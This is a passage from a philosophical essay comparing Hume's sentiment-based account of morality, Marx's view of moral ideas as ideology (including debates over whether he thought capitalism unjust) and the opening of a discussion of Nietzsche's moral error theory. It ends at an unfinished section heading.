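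Hume knew that the comparison could lead to a different conclusion. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he sets out the view that a thousand different feelings about the same object "are all right", and that it is as fruitless to look for real beauty as for "the real sweet or real bitter". He argues in reply that experienced and unprejudiced critics set a standard. But he also concedes that some of our apparent agreement about morals is only verbal, since everybody praises virtue because the word "virtue" implies praise in every language. Sayre-McCord (1994) points out in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* that what one person calls bravery, another calls foolhardiness.

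Many of the disagreements that remain are about facts. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume says that we redraw the boundaries of good and evil when we learn more about what benefits people. We naturally praise giving money to beggars, but we think less of it if we see that it encourages idleness. The ancients admired people who killed tyrants, until people learned from experience that assassinations make princes more suspicious and cruel. Moralists condemned luxury because they thought it caused corruption and civil war, so evidence that it encourages industry gives us a reason to stop. Similarly, a shopper changes her mind about the colour of a coat when she sees it in daylight.

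Other disagreements may remain even when people agree on all the facts. Two sisters might agree about everything that will happen if one of them moves abroad and leaves their elderly father, and still disagree about whether she should go. The English philosopher Bernard Williams once admired Hume but came to think Hume suffered from a "somewhat terminal degree of optimism". Russell writes in *Hume's optimism and Williams's pessimism* that Williams thought Hume overestimated how alike people's feelings are and underestimated how much moral outlooks differ between cultures.

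This is a good objection to Hume's confidence that people will agree, but a weaker one to his claim about practice. The sisters disagreed before either had read Hume. A realist could assure them that there is an answer, but would find it no easier to settle their argument.

Colour also differs from morals in that it places us under no obligation. You can buy a red coat without caring whether the red is in the cloth. But a witness who risks her life to tell the truth may do so because she thinks lying would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it. Hume would say that her hatred of lying moves her, and that she will still have it after reading him. Perhaps she will, but the example of the dyer gives us no reason to expect it.

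### A friend and a distant benefactor

Our standard for colour is roughly how things look in daylight to people with normal sight. Sayre-McCord observes that this standard could have been different, and that we might change it if we evolved to see ultraviolet light. Hume's general point of view is a similar standard for judging character.

Suppose that a friend sat with you every day while you were ill, and that you read about a doctor in China two hundred years ago who treated the poor of his town without charge. You feel much more warmly towards your friend. On the account that Hume gives in the *Treatise*, you could compare their characters as follows:

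1. You notice that your warmth depends partly on your own position. Your friend is close to you and helped you, and the doctor is distant and did not.
2. You realise that other people are in different positions. If everyone judged only from their own, they would constantly contradict one another, and you would have to change your opinion whenever a friend moved away or a stranger became a friend.
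3. You therefore set aside your own interest and sympathise with your friend, the doctor and the people who have dealings with each of them.
4. You consider how such characters usually affect people, and ignore luck. If a flood had kept the doctor from his patients, he would have been no less kind.
5. You judge both as you would if you were equally close to them, and you may conclude that the doctor was the better person.

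Our feelings may not follow our judgement. Hume says that we may feel more affection for a faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, one of Julius Caesar's assassins, whom we have only read about. We don't call the servant more praiseworthy, because we know that we would admire Brutus more if we were as close to him. When our feelings are too "stubborn" to correct, we can at least correct our language. Similarly, a beautiful face gives us less pleasure from twenty paces away, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful.

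If you insist that your friend is the better person just because she helped you, Hume can say that you are mistaken without appealing to mind-independent moral facts. You are wrong about how the two characters would strike people judging them from the shared standpoint. You would also be wrong to treat the doctor's good luck as merit.

In the conclusion to the second *Enquiry*, Hume finds the same standard in our choice of words. A man who calls another his enemy speaks only for himself, but if he calls the other man vicious, he expects his audience to agree, so he has to choose a standpoint they can share. When the factory owner's friend calls him honest out of loyalty, he is expressing a personal feeling with a word that implies this shared standpoint.

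*Passionate Objectivity* (Swain 1992) argues that moral judgements can therefore be objective even though we base them on feelings. How big a tower looks depends on the tower and on where you stand. Once you allow for where you stand, you can learn about the tower from what you see, and Swain thinks we can learn about people's characters from moral feelings corrected in the same way. This is a reasonable use of "objective", but the doctor's virtue, unlike the tower's height, still depends on how human beings respond to him.

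Sayre-McCord argues that Hume asks us to judge a person by considering only the "narrow circle" of people around them and the usual effects of a character like theirs. This is a humbler standard than the one philosophers have often found in Hume, which takes his spectator to be an ideal observer who knows everything and is impartial between everyone. None of us knows how an ideal observer would respond, so we would probably go on disagreeing about it, but we have some chance of finding out the usual effects of a person's character.

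This makes the standard usable, but it may leave people out. Sayre-McCord notes that a statesman's circle is his own country. A minister who enriched his country by ruining its neighbour might therefore seem virtuous. Sayre-McCord suggests that Hume would ask why we should care about people outside the circle if we feel no sympathy for them. But we often do feel sympathy for them, and Hume says that barbarous behaviour displeases us "in any country or in any age of the world". He could criticise the minister on the neighbours' behalf, but only by widening the circle.

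Cohon (2019), in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith*, asks whether Hume's account makes us blame too many people. In one example, Roland is bitterly disappointed because Abigail worked harder and won the promotion he wanted. If we sympathise with Roland, and Abigail's ambition caused his suffering, it seems we should disapprove of her. The general point of view helps here, because her hard work also benefits her and her employer. It helps less with Cohon's other example, a woman who pushes someone downstairs because hallucinated voices order her to. Her illness may be lasting and may harm everyone around her, but we don't usually blame her for it, and Hume does not adequately explain why.

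In *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, Chamberlain denies that the second *Enquiry* requires us to correct our moral feelings at all. A man hanging high up in a strong iron cage cannot help imagining that he will fall, because he associates heights with falling. Chamberlain thinks we similarly associate kindness with the happiness it usually causes, so we automatically approve of the Chinese doctor as strongly as we would of a similar doctor nearby. We then take up the common point of view just by expressing this approval and leaving out other feelings, such as gratitude. Chamberlain admits that the *Treatise* says we correct our "different sentiments of virtue", so the steps above fit that book better. On either interpretation, a man who calls his rival vicious out of resentment has misused the word.

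The standard is weaker than many moral philosophers would like. As Russell points out, it offers no test of right and wrong and no rule for deciding between virtues. Honesty and kindness are both virtues by this standard, but it may not settle whether you should tell a dying friend that his novel is bad.

### Whether the moral sense approves of itself

We sometimes stop trusting a feeling when we learn where it came from. If you discover that you dislike a colleague only because you envy her, you will probably be ashamed of the dislike. Hume thought that learning the source of our moral feelings would not discredit them. He says in *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of the *Treatise*, that the moral sense gains new force when it "approves of those principles, from whence it is deriv'd".

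If you approve of a doctor because he was kind, Hume would say it is because you sympathise with the people kindness helps. You also approve of sympathy itself, because it makes people more considerate. Hume thought this gave him an advantage over philosophers who, like Hutcheson, treat the moral sense as an original instinct. He says they can defend virtue well enough, but cannot offer the satisfaction of approving of where our moral sense comes from.

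It is not clear how much Hume meant this to prove. He introduces the passage by saying he has plenty to appeal to if it is proper to "bribe the readers assent" with something other than solid argument. Sayre-McCord takes the idea more seriously, and hopes that whatever explains our moral views might also justify them in our own eyes. He credits the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard with a good account of this idea, which she calls reflective endorsement.

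Other moral codes could pass the same test, however. A duellist who learns that his code of honour comes from pride may be delighted, because he admires pride. If we object that pride gets people killed, we are judging his code by our sympathy for the victims, which he may regard as weakness. Hume's test can embarrass people whose values come from something they despise, but we cannot use it to choose between the duellist's values and the doctor's.

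### Justice as an invention

Hume extends this self-approval to justice, although he thinks people invented justice. He calls it an artificial virtue, unlike natural virtues such as kindness. By justice he mainly means respect for property. He explains the duty to keep promises in a similar way, so the rule that the factory owner must pay the agreed wage is also artificial in this sense.

The invention of justice begins with self-interest. Goods are scarce, and people care most about themselves and those close to them, so nobody can count on keeping what they have. Everyone gains if they all leave one another's possessions alone, and each person is willing to do so as long as the others do. Hume calls this a convention, and it does not require a promise. He compares it to two men rowing a boat, who keep in time because it suits them both.

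A kind act usually helps someone, but a single just act may do more harm than good. Hume says that judges sometimes take from a poor man to give to a rich one, and that the benefit comes from the whole system of rules. The people who invented the system were thinking chiefly of their own interest, and moral approval came later. Once the system exists, we sympathise with everyone who benefits from it, and we come to approve of justice even in distant countries and ages. Hume can therefore call justice artificial but our approval of it natural.

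Hume thinks justice is an invention, but not one that could go out of fashion. He argues that the interest that led people to create it is the same everywhere and that no other invention could serve it, so the rules of justice are at least "as immutable as human nature". This is a better argument for having some rules of property than for having any particular ones. Possession can be as stable where all the children share an inheritance as where the eldest son inherits everything.

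Basing justice on mutual advantage also leaves some people unprotected. In the second *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak to make us feel their resentment. He says we should treat them gently but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. Sayre-McCord calls this "justice's silence concerning the weak", and warns more generally that anyone who explains a widespread moral view will probably explain one that many of us find inadequate. Sympathy could still make us disapprove of how stronger people treated these creatures, but it would then lead us to criticise the convention of justice rather than approve of it.

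### The sensible knave

Suppose the factory owner can take a few pence from every wage packet, and nobody will ever discover the false entries. People will still make and keep agreements, and he will be richer. Hume calls someone who reasons like this a "sensible knave". The knave accepts that honesty is a good general rule, but thinks it wisest to follow the rule and take advantage of the exceptions. Hume concedes that justice may be the one virtue that sometimes leaves a person worse off overall.

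Hume admits that finding an answer to satisfy the knave would be "a little difficult", and his reply is really for honest people. They hate treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, and they value their peace of mind. They also have the satisfaction of watching knaves give in to one temptation too many and lose their reputations. Even a knave whom nobody catches has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

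Hume claimed that a mind which has failed in its duties to society can never "bear its own survey", but the knave can answer that he has a good opinion of himself. He may even agree that his character is vicious when he considers it from the general point of view, yet be no more willing to reform than Hume was to pay for rebuilding the badly planned house. Other people may approve of their moral sense and act on it, but that gives the knave no reason to do the same.

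A rationalist would call the knave irrational, which Hume cannot do. But the accusation probably would not make the knave more honest. The speaker in "The Sceptic" admits that his philosophy has no remedy for someone who lacks sympathy and does not care what others think of him, and he asks whether any other philosophy has one.

A harder case for Hume's theory is an honest reader whom it turns into a knave. She may always have kept her word because she thought she had to, whether or not anyone gained by it. Hume teaches her that people keep promises because the general practice is useful, and she can see that one secret breach will not damage the practice. He relies on her continuing to hate the idea of cheating. Many readers would, but some might not, and the theory would then affect their conduct in a way he did not want.

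In the same section, Hume says that anyone who publishes a harmful truth about morals does so with "a bad grace", and that people will try to bury it. He was confident that his own theory would do good, because it presented virtue as gentle, cheerful and in everyone's interest.

### The monkish virtues

He also wanted to persuade people to stop admiring some of the qualities they called virtues. The *Treatise* ends by comparing the philosopher to an anatomist, whose dissections look hideous but help a painter draw. Hume hoped his theory would help practical moralists in the same way and make their advice "more correct in its precepts". In the second *Enquiry* he applies the theory to religious self-denial.

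Hume's test of a virtue is whether a quality of mind is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. In his example, guests congratulate a man on his daughter's marriage to Cleanthes. One says that Cleanthes treats everyone fairly, and another that he is hardworking and quick to learn. A third has found him very entertaining in company, and a fourth admires how serenely he has borne misfortune. These qualities are, in order, useful to others, useful to Cleanthes himself, agreeable to others, and agreeable to himself.

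Hume then argues that celibacy, fasting, penance, solitude and the other "monkish virtues" do not make a man richer, more valuable to society or better company, and do not help him enjoy his own life. He says they dull the mind, harden the heart and sour the temper. He therefore moves them to "the catalogue of vices", and remarks that a gloomy fanatic may earn a place in the calendar of saints after his death, but hardly anyone will want to know him while he is alive.

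Hume objects that people admire fasting only under the influence of "superstition and false religion". He thinks that if they gave up those beliefs and looked at what fasting does to people, they would stop admiring it, but that they would go on admiring kindness however closely they looked at its effects. He does not object to fasting merely because people project merit onto it. If his theory is right, they project merit onto kindness too, and he has no wish to discredit kindness.

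A monk could reply that Hume has consulted only people like himself. Hume says that "men of sense" everywhere reject these virtues, but he seems to count people as men of sense partly because they reject them. We can apply his test without appealing to men of sense, by asking what silence and solitude do for the people who practise them. Some monks find silence deeply agreeable, and if it harms nobody, then by Hume's own standard it is a virtue.

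Humility is also on his list, and it might count as a virtue again in the same way if humble people turned out to be easier to work with or quicker to admit mistakes. Fasting for its own sake is harder to defend, unless the monk is right that God rewards it. Few habits could then be more useful, so Hume's case against fasting depends on his rejection of that belief as well as on his account of moral feeling.

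## Marx on morality as ideology

Hume reclassified fasting as a vice but still counted respect for property as a virtue. He thought people had invented the rules of property because everybody gains from them. Marx agreed that people had made the rules, but he thought such rules can benefit one class far more than another and still seem just to nearly everybody, including the people who lose by them.

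### Why morality has no history of its own

Marx's fullest account of where moral ideas come from is in *The German Ideology*, a polemic against the Young Hegelians that he and Engels did not publish in their lifetimes. The Young Hegelians were philosophers who had criticised religion and who blamed false ideas for people's lack of freedom. Marx replied that they were only fighting phrases with other phrases. Losing faith in God, for example, would not free a weaver from having to work in the mill.

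Marx proposed to explain people's ideas by starting from how they get food, clothing and shelter. Morality, religion and metaphysics, he wrote, "have no history, no development". He knew that moral ideas change, but he meant that people change them in the course of changing how they work and trade, so a history of moral ideas alone would leave out the causes. Marx and Engels mention historians who say that honour and loyalty were the dominant ideas under the aristocracy, and freedom and equality under the bourgeoisie, the class that owns capital. That may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the dominant ideas changed. An explanation in Marx's style might be that loyalty suited lords, who needed men to stay with them for life, while freedom suited manufacturers, who needed men free to leave their village and sign a contract.

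In Marx's view, morality seems independent because of a division of labour. Once some people work with their hands and others only with their minds, the thinkers can suppose that thought develops by itself, and they produce "pure" theology, philosophy and ethics. He names priests as the earliest such thinkers.

Marx compares ideology to a camera obscura, a dark box in which light from a small hole throws an upside-down picture on the opposite wall. Someone who sees the picture has not reasoned badly, since anyone in the box would see the same thing. The comparison suits people who absorb an ideology without being stupid or dishonest, but it does not explain how Marx himself escaped ideology. In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), he and Engels say that some bourgeois thinkers join the workers because they have come to understand the historical movement as a whole. This is a partial explanation,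 but any sect could give the same account of its converts.

Marx thought an idea could depend on production and still be true. He says that even natural science gets its aim and material from trade and industry, yet he accepted chemistry. Moral ideas are ideology, in the critical sense, only if they also persist because they serve a class or a social order and hide this from the people who hold them.

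### From ownership to eternal justice

Marx's remarks about how this happens are scattered, but together they suggest four steps:

1. Some people own the land, factories and machines. Most others own only their ability to work, and have to sell it to live. Marx calls such arrangements relations of production.
2. The owners gain as long as this continues, so they have an interest in other people accepting it.
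3. Some ideas make acceptance easier. If workers believe that the owner has a right to his factory and that a freely made bargain is fair, he does not need soldiers at the gate. The owners also control most of the means of spreading ideas, such as newspapers and schools.
4. People come to regard these ideas as true for everyone and at all times.

Marx and Engels explain the last step by how a class comes to power. To get labourers to help overthrow the nobility, the French bourgeoisie had to present its own interest as the interest of all. At first this was largely true, because the other classes also wanted to be rid of the nobles, and some workers later rose into the bourgeoisie. The universal language remained in use after the classes' interests diverged.

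In the *Manifesto*, Marx and Engels accuse the bourgeoisie of turning its own form of property into "eternal laws of nature and of reason". They add that every ruling class has made this mistake, and that the bourgeois can see it clearly in ancient or feudal property. They also consider the objection that some truths, such as freedom and justice, are common to all societies. They reply that all past societies have had exploitation in common too, so it is no wonder that their moral ideas resemble one another.

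This reply is clever but not very strong. Past societies have had many other things in common, such as scarce food, helpless children and vulnerability to attack, and Hume would use facts like these to explain the constant part of morality. To show that exploitation is the real cause, Marx would need a society without exploitation whose members had no use for the idea of justice, and he thought no such society had existed since classes first appeared.

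### A fair day's wage

Engels's *A Fair Day's Wages for a Fair Day's Work* (1881) attacked the phrase in its title, which had been the motto of the English labour movement for fifty years. Marx had already provided the figures for the attack in *Capital Volume One* (1867). Suppose that a man is paid three shillings for a twelve-hour day, during which his labour adds six shillings to the value of what he makes. On Marx's account, he has sold his labour-power, or his capacity to work for a day, rather than his labour. Three shillings is what it costs to maintain that capacity with food, rent and clothing, so the employer has paid its full value. But the man needs only six hours to produce three shillings' worth of value, and he works the other six for nothing.

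Marx calls the appearance that a wage pays for every hour of work "the basis of all the juridical notions of both labourer and capitalist". A medieval serf could see which part of his work was unpaid, because he did it on the lord's land and on different days. A slave seems to work entirely for nothing, even during the hours in which he produces the equivalent of his own food. A wage-earner who gets three shillings for twelve hours naturally thinks of it as the price of twelve hours' work, and if his pay rises to four shillings, he thinks the price has gone up. The owner doesn't see the unpaid work either, because he believes he profits by buying cheap and selling dear.

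When such a worker asks whether his wage is fair, he compares it with what the mill down the road pays. He may strike for another sixpence, but he does not ask why somebody else owns the mill. In *Value, Price and Profit*, an 1865 address, Marx supported strikes over pay and said that workers who gave them up would sink into a mass of "broken wretches". But he wanted workers to replace their "conservative motto" about fair wages with a demand to abolish the wages system.

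The example answers a common objection to Marx, raised by a critic in the libertarian publication Mises Daily, who asks why an individual would ever put the interest of his class above his own. On this account nobody has to, because the owner's belief suits him personally and the worker is drawing an obvious conclusion from his pay. Newspapers may help spread the belief, but they are not necessary.

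The figures depend on the labour theory of value, according to which a product's value comes from the labour needed to make it. Most economists have since given up this theory. If machines and the owner's willingness to take risks also add value, the second three shillings are not obviously the product of unpaid work, and it is disputed whether the wage conceals any. Engels has an argument that is less vulnerable to this objection. An owner who cannot agree terms with a worker can wait and live on his capital, but the worker needs the wage to eat. One can think their bargain unfair for that reason without holding any theory of value.

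### Whether the benefit explains the belief

Marx's figures help to explain how people come to believe that wages are fair. He must also claim that the belief persists *because* it stabilises the system, which seems to put the effect before its cause.

The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He called it functional explanation, and one of his examples was that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them to fly. Future flights do not reach back and hollow out the bones. What does the explaining is a fact that was already true of birds, that hollow bones *would* help them. Cohen's account of the belief in fair wages would go like this:

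1. In a capitalist society, the belief that wages are fair would help to keep the relations of production stable.
2. When a belief would have that effect in a society, it tends to take hold there.
3. So the belief that wages are fair took hold.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second line. Cohen thought that we could have good evidence for such a generalisation without knowing how it works. Before Darwin, for example, naturalists were justified in thinking that animals have their organs because those organs are useful to them.

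The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected, in a 1982 article and then in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), that a belief can regularly accompany a benefit without existing because of it. For instance, poverty might make people both devout and too tired to rebel. Devout districts would then have peaceful factories, but the peace would not explain the devotion. Biologists can rule out such coincidences because, through natural selection, an organ's usefulness helps it spread. Elster wanted Marxists to identify a similar feedback loop, in which a belief's benefit to some group helps to maintain the belief in a traceable way, without anyone in the group intending it.

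Such a loop is easy to imagine. Mills whose workers think their wages are fair might have fewer strikes and make more money. Their owners might then give more to the local school, without intending to prevent strikes, and the schoolmaster might teach the next generation that an honest bargain is a fair one. But someone would have to show that this happened in enough places to explain why the belief is so common.

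Elster's demand seems reasonable. Naturalists had thousands of species to compare, whereas historians have rather few modes of production, and it is often a matter of opinion whether a moral idea suits a particular mode. The wage example makes Marx's difficulty worse. If workers think their wages fair simply because every hour looks paid, they would think so whether or not it helped the owners. The belief would be a by-product of the wage system, and its convenience to the owners would not explain why workers hold it.

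### What Engels added

Engels came close to admitting the gap in an 1893 letter, *Engels to Franz Mehring*, written ten years after Marx's death. He says that he and Marx had put so much weight on deriving ideas from economic facts that they neglected "the ways and means by which these notions, etc., come about". He also denies that they had ever thought ideas have no effect on history. He says an idea produced by economic causes can affect those causes in turn, as Elster's loop requires.

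The same letter contains the phrase "false consciousness", which Liberation School, a socialist website, says Marx never used. Engels applies it to a thinker who does not know the real motives behind his thinking and imagines false ones. Engels's description brings Marx's theory closer to the suspicion of hidden motives that Ricœur had in mind, but it does not fit the wage-earner, who has no hidden motive for thinking he is paid for twelve hours.

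Engels said more than Marx about morality as such. In *Anti-Dühring* (1878) he argued that all morality so far had been class morality, and that three kinds coexisted in the Europe of his day: a Christian and feudal one, a bourgeois one, and a proletarian one that belonged to the future. He thought that even the commandment against stealing depends on private property. In a society where nobody had a motive to steal, people would laugh at a preacher who solemnly told them not to. But Engels also believed that morality had on the whole made progress, and that a truly human morality would become possible once people had abolished classes and then forgotten them.

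Readers often treat the theory of morality in Engels's *Anti-Dühring* as Marx's own. Marx knew the book and contributed a chapter to it, so he may have agreed, but he did not promise a truly human morality in his own works. An objection to that promise therefore applies primarily to Engels.

### Feuerbach's God and Marx's commodity

Marx found a theory of projection in Ludwig Feuerbach, not in Hume. Scholars of religion often credit Feuerbach with a classic "projection" theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Andreas Feuerbach*. In *Essence of Christianity* (1841), Feuerbach argued that people take what is best in human nature, such as reason, love and justice, remove the limits that every individual has, and worship the result as another being. The ancient Germans admired warriors most, so their highest god was a god of war. If birds had a god, he says, it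 would have wings.

For Feuerbach, people project human nature onto an imaginary being. They do not know they are doing it, though followers of each religion notice it in older religions and call them idolatry. People can stop by understanding what God is, and Feuerbach wrote his book to help them do so. Their morality would survive. "Goodness, justice, and wisdom do not become chimeras" if God is a chimera, he says, because people admired these qualities first and attributed them to God afterwards. He even thought that such qualities have a reality of their own and that we recognize their truth directly. Hume would have asked what reality justice has apart from our feelings about it.

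Marx thought that Feuerbach had stopped too early. In his 1845 notes on Feuerbach, he argued that once we have traced the heavenly world to the earthly one, we should ask what is wrong on earth that makes people look for a heaven, and then put it right. In the first chapter of *Capital* (1867), he described a similar illusion in the market, which he called commodity fetishism.

On Marx's account, a coat's value is a relation between the tailor's labour and the labour of everyone else who produces for the market, but it appears to them as a quality of the coat. When the coat exchanges for twenty yards of linen, the tailor and the weaver may never meet, because only their products come together in the market. People say the coat is worth so much, just as they say it weighs so much, though no chemist could find its worth in the cloth. In *Alienation* (1977), Bertell Ollman quotes Marx's description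 of value as "a relation between persons expressed as a relation between things". The illusion is most complete with money lent at interest, which Marx discusses in *Capital Vol. III*. Money in a bank seems to grow by itself, and people no longer see the workers whose labour pays the interest.

Marx considers comparing the value of commodities to sight, as Hume had done with vice, but rejects the comparison. When we see something, he says, light actually passes from the object to the eye. The value of a coat has no connection with its physical properties, so he thinks religion is the better comparison.

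But understanding commodity fetishism does not cure it, whereas Feuerbach thought understanding could cure religion. Marx says that discovering the source of value leaves the appearance as it was, just as the air stayed the same after chemists discovered which gases it contains. A tailor who has read *Capital* must still ask what his coat will fetch, and a fall in its price can still ruin him. His illusion has a basis in fact, since producers in a market do deal with one another through their goods. A serf knows how many days he owes his lord, and a peasant family knows who spun the yarn, so neither is under this illusion about their work. Marx concludes that only people who own the means of production in common and work to an agreed plan could be free of it. That may be optimistic, since someone working to a plan for forty million people would know most of the others only as numbers.

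Hume's projection differs from both of these. He thinks that we project a feeling, and that no discovery or revolution would stop us having it, because it is part of human nature.

Marx applied the idea of fetishism to economic value, not to vice. But he also held that the fairness of a wage looks like a feature of the bargain because of the relation between owners and workers. He and Hume could both be right. Hume explains why someone feels disapproval when a factory owner cheats his workers, and Marx explains why she feels it about a false entry in the wage book but not about the agreed wage.

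### Whether Marx thought capitalism unjust

Marx's verdict on the agreed wage is hard to establish. His most explicit statement about justice comes in a discussion of loans in *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published in 1894. A man borrows £100, makes a £20 profit with it and pays the lender £5. The English banker J. W. Gilbart had said that natural justice requires the borrower to share his profit. Marx calls this nonsense. He says a transaction is just "whenever it corresponds, is appropriate, to the mode of production", and unjust whenever it contradicts that mode. By this standard, he says, slavery and fraud in the quality of goods are unjust under capitalism.

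By this standard the reader is right about the factory owner. He broke the agreement, and capitalism depends on people keeping agreements. But if he had paid the three shillings he promised, he would have acted justly, even though he kept the other three.

The American philosopher Allen Wood accepted this conclusion in *The Marxian Critique of Justice* (1972). On his reading, Marx thought standards of justice belong to particular modes of production, and capitalist exploitation is just by the only standard that applies to it. Marx condemned capitalism for making people servile, insecure and stunted, which is bad whether or not it is unjust. Wood can also cite the first volume of *Capital*, where Marx says an owner who gets more value from a day's labour-power than he paid for it has had good luck, and has done the seller no *Unrecht*. The standard English translation uses "injury", but the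 German word also means "injustice".

Ziyad Husami replied in *Marx on Distributive Justice* (1978) that Marx repeatedly calls the owner's gain robbery and theft, and that robbery is unjust. Husami took Marx's remark about loans as a report of the standards that prevail under capitalism, not an endorsement of them. Workers can judge capitalism by standards of their own. Marx's theory allows this, since he thought a revolutionary class has revolutionary ideas.

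Gary Young's *Doing Marx Justice* (1981) identifies three ways to reconcile Marx's claim that the worker is robbed with his claim that the worker is treated justly. Wood says Marx did not mean "rob" in the ordinary sense, and Husami says he did not mean "unjust" in the ordinary sense. Young had earlier suggested that Marx used both words in their ordinary senses but was talking about two transactions. On this reading, the worker gets a just price when he sells his labour-power, and the owner robs him later, in the factory. Norman Geras likewise finds two sides to the wage relation in *Capital*, an equal exchange in the market and a compulsion to work some hours without reward in production.

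The other important text is Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), his comments on a draft programme for the German socialists. The draft called for a "fair distribution" of what labour produces. Marx asks whether the bourgeois do not say that the present distribution is fair, and whether it is not in fact the only fair one on the basis of the present mode of production. This sounds like Wood's Marx. But he then describes how a communist society might distribute goods soon after the revolution:

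1. Society sets aside part of the product for new machinery, schools, health care and people who cannot work.
2. Each worker receives a certificate for the hours he has worked, less a deduction for these common funds.
3. He exchanges it for goods that took the same number of hours to make.

In the first phase of communism, everyone is measured by the same standard and nobody lives off another person's work, but a strong man who can work longer gets more than a weak one. If two men work equally hard and one has four children to feed, his family will be poorer. Marx calls these results "defects", though he thinks them unavoidable at this stage, since right "can never be higher than the economic structure of society". Society can give to each according to his needs only later, when goods are abundant and people want to work.

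Geras asked by what standard these are defects. Marx seems to rank distribution by need above distribution by work, and both above capitalism, which looks very much like a view about justice. In *The Controversy about Marx and Justice* (1985), Geras concluded that Marx did think capitalism unjust, but did not think that he thought so. Marx had tied the word "justice" so closely to each society's legal rules that he failed to recognise his own principle as a principle of justice. Wood's defenders can answer that Marx speaks of leaving the horizon of right behind, not of finding a better right.

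Steven Lukes, in *Marxism and Morality* (1985), thought the dispute was part of a wider paradox. Marx dismisses moral talk as ideological rubbish, yet he fills his books with moral condemnation. Lukes resolved it by distinguishing a morality of rights and justice from a morality of emancipation. People need rules of justice when their interests conflict over scarce goods, as Hume also thought, and Marx expected communism to remove the conflict. Marx could therefore reject the morality of rights as something people would outgrow, while holding to the morality of emancipation, which called for freeing them from wage labour. Lukes did not think the conflict would disappear, because even generous people with plenty to share can disagree about what is good for a child or a city, and they may need rights to protect them from others who mean well.

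Jaime Edwards and Brian Leiter, in *Marx* (2025), are closer to Wood. They think Marx did not need a moral theory, because workers who understand their situation will want to end capitalism for their own sake. This fits Marx's contempt for preaching. But self-interest may not be enough, since a worker might do better by staying at home while others take the risks. Nor would self-interest explain why Engels, whose family owned cotton mills, took the workers' side.

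Geras's conclusion is untidy, but it explains more of what Marx wrote than the other readings do. On Geras's reading, Marx means both what he says about loans and what he says about robbery. If that is correct, Marx's attack on morality is more limited than Marx supposed, because he was relying on a moral standard he had not examined.

### Whether the worst-off defend the system

Marx expected people at the bottom of society to accept much of the moral case for it, at least until they organised. In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed a related idea, which they called system justification, that people are motivated to see their society as fair. They took the term "false consciousness" from the Marxist tradition. In 2003 Jost and colleagues went further and hypothesised that poor people might defend the system even more than rich people do, because they have the most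 to explain away. Five US national surveys gave this some support. For example, respondents on low incomes were more likely than those on high incomes to say that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard.

Mark Brandt tested the bolder hypothesis in 2013 with data from 151,794 people, drawn from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. On average, low-status people did not see the system as more legitimate than high-status people did. The relationship was usually close to zero, or high-status people were more approving. Brandt also found little sign of the predicted effect in more unequal countries or in those with more civil liberties.

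Later studies mostly agree with him. Salvador Vargas-Salfate and colleagues (2018) surveyed 14,936 people in 19 countries and found that those of higher status justified the system more. Research in China by Li and colleagues (2020) suggests one reason the results vary. People with less income and education defended the system more, but people who *thought* of themselves as ranking low defended it less. Marx might have welcomed the second finding, since he expected workers to stop accepting the system as they became aware of their position.

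These findings count against the 2003 hypothesis but not necessarily against Marx, who never said that workers believe more firmly than owners that wages are fair. If 80 per cent of the rich and 60 per cent of the poor thought the system fair, Jost's bolder prediction would fail, but most of the people the system disadvantages would still consent to it.

The surveys also do not show why people answer as they do. A cleaner who says that large pay differences are necessary may be trying to feel better about her own wage, or repeating what she learned at school. She may also have thought about incentives and be right. To support Marx, researchers would have to show that people like her hold the belief because it keeps the system stable, and they cannot show that by asking people whether they hold it.

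## Nietzsche on the origins and value of morality

Marx thought that a society's moral ideas suit the people at the top, and that people at the bottom come to accept them. Nietzsche thought something like the reverse had happened in Europe, and that weak people had invented a morality that suited them, which the strong in time accepted too.

Nietzsche thinks that the judgements of this morality are mistaken, because there are no moral facts for them to describe. He also thinks that this morality does harm, because it stunts people who might have achieved great things. One can accept either criticism and reject the other. For example, a child's false belief that a monster lives in the canal may keep her from drowning.

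### Moral judgement and alchemy

In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Nietzsche claims to be the first philosopher to see that "there are no moral facts at all". He says that people who make moral judgements, like religious people, believe in things that are not real. He considers their judgements nonsense if taken literally, but values them as evidence about the people who make them.

Eight years earlier, in *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche had distinguished two ways of denying morality. One is to deny that people act from the moral motives they claim to have, as the French aphorist La Rochefoucauld did. If a man gave money to a beggar and said he did it out of duty, La Rochefoucauld would suspect that he wanted someone to see him. Nietzsche thinks such suspicions are often right, but his own view is that even if the man really acted from duty, his belief in duty rests on an error. "I deny morality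 as I deny alchemy," Nietzsche writes. Alchemists sincerely acted on their beliefs, but those beliefs were false.

He adds that only a fool would deny that people should avoid many of the actions they call immoral, though "for other reasons than hitherto". A factory owner who agreed with Nietzsche might therefore still pay his workers what he had promised, but he would need a reason other than that cheating them is wrong.

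In the previous aphorism, Nietzsche suggests how the error might have begun. Suppose your neighbour's hammering keeps you awake. You notice only what the noise does to you, then assume he meant to do it, and finally decide that he is harmful by nature. Nietzsche asks whether all morality started like this, when people took whatever hurt them to be evil in itself. Hume had noticed a similar mistake in people who think an enemy vicious, but he expected people to correct it by taking the general point of view, whereas Nietzsche suspects that morality grew out of it.

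Hassan, in *Nietzschean Moral Error Theory*, finds two arguments in Nietzsche for denying moral facts. The first is that moral judgements assume people are ultimately responsible for what they do, and Nietzsche thinks nobody is. The second is that we can explain moral judgements by the feelings of the people who make them and the history that shaped those feelings, so we don't need moral facts to explain them. In a passage of *Daybreak* that Hassan quotes, Nietzsche calls our moral judgements "images and fantasies based on a physiological process unknown to us".

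Hume did not use the argument about responsibility, because he thought we can blame people without supposing that they are free in any such ultimate sense. The argument about feelings is close to his own, but Hume looked for feelings that nearly all human beings share, while Nietzsche looked for the feelings of particular kinds of people.

### Value as a present

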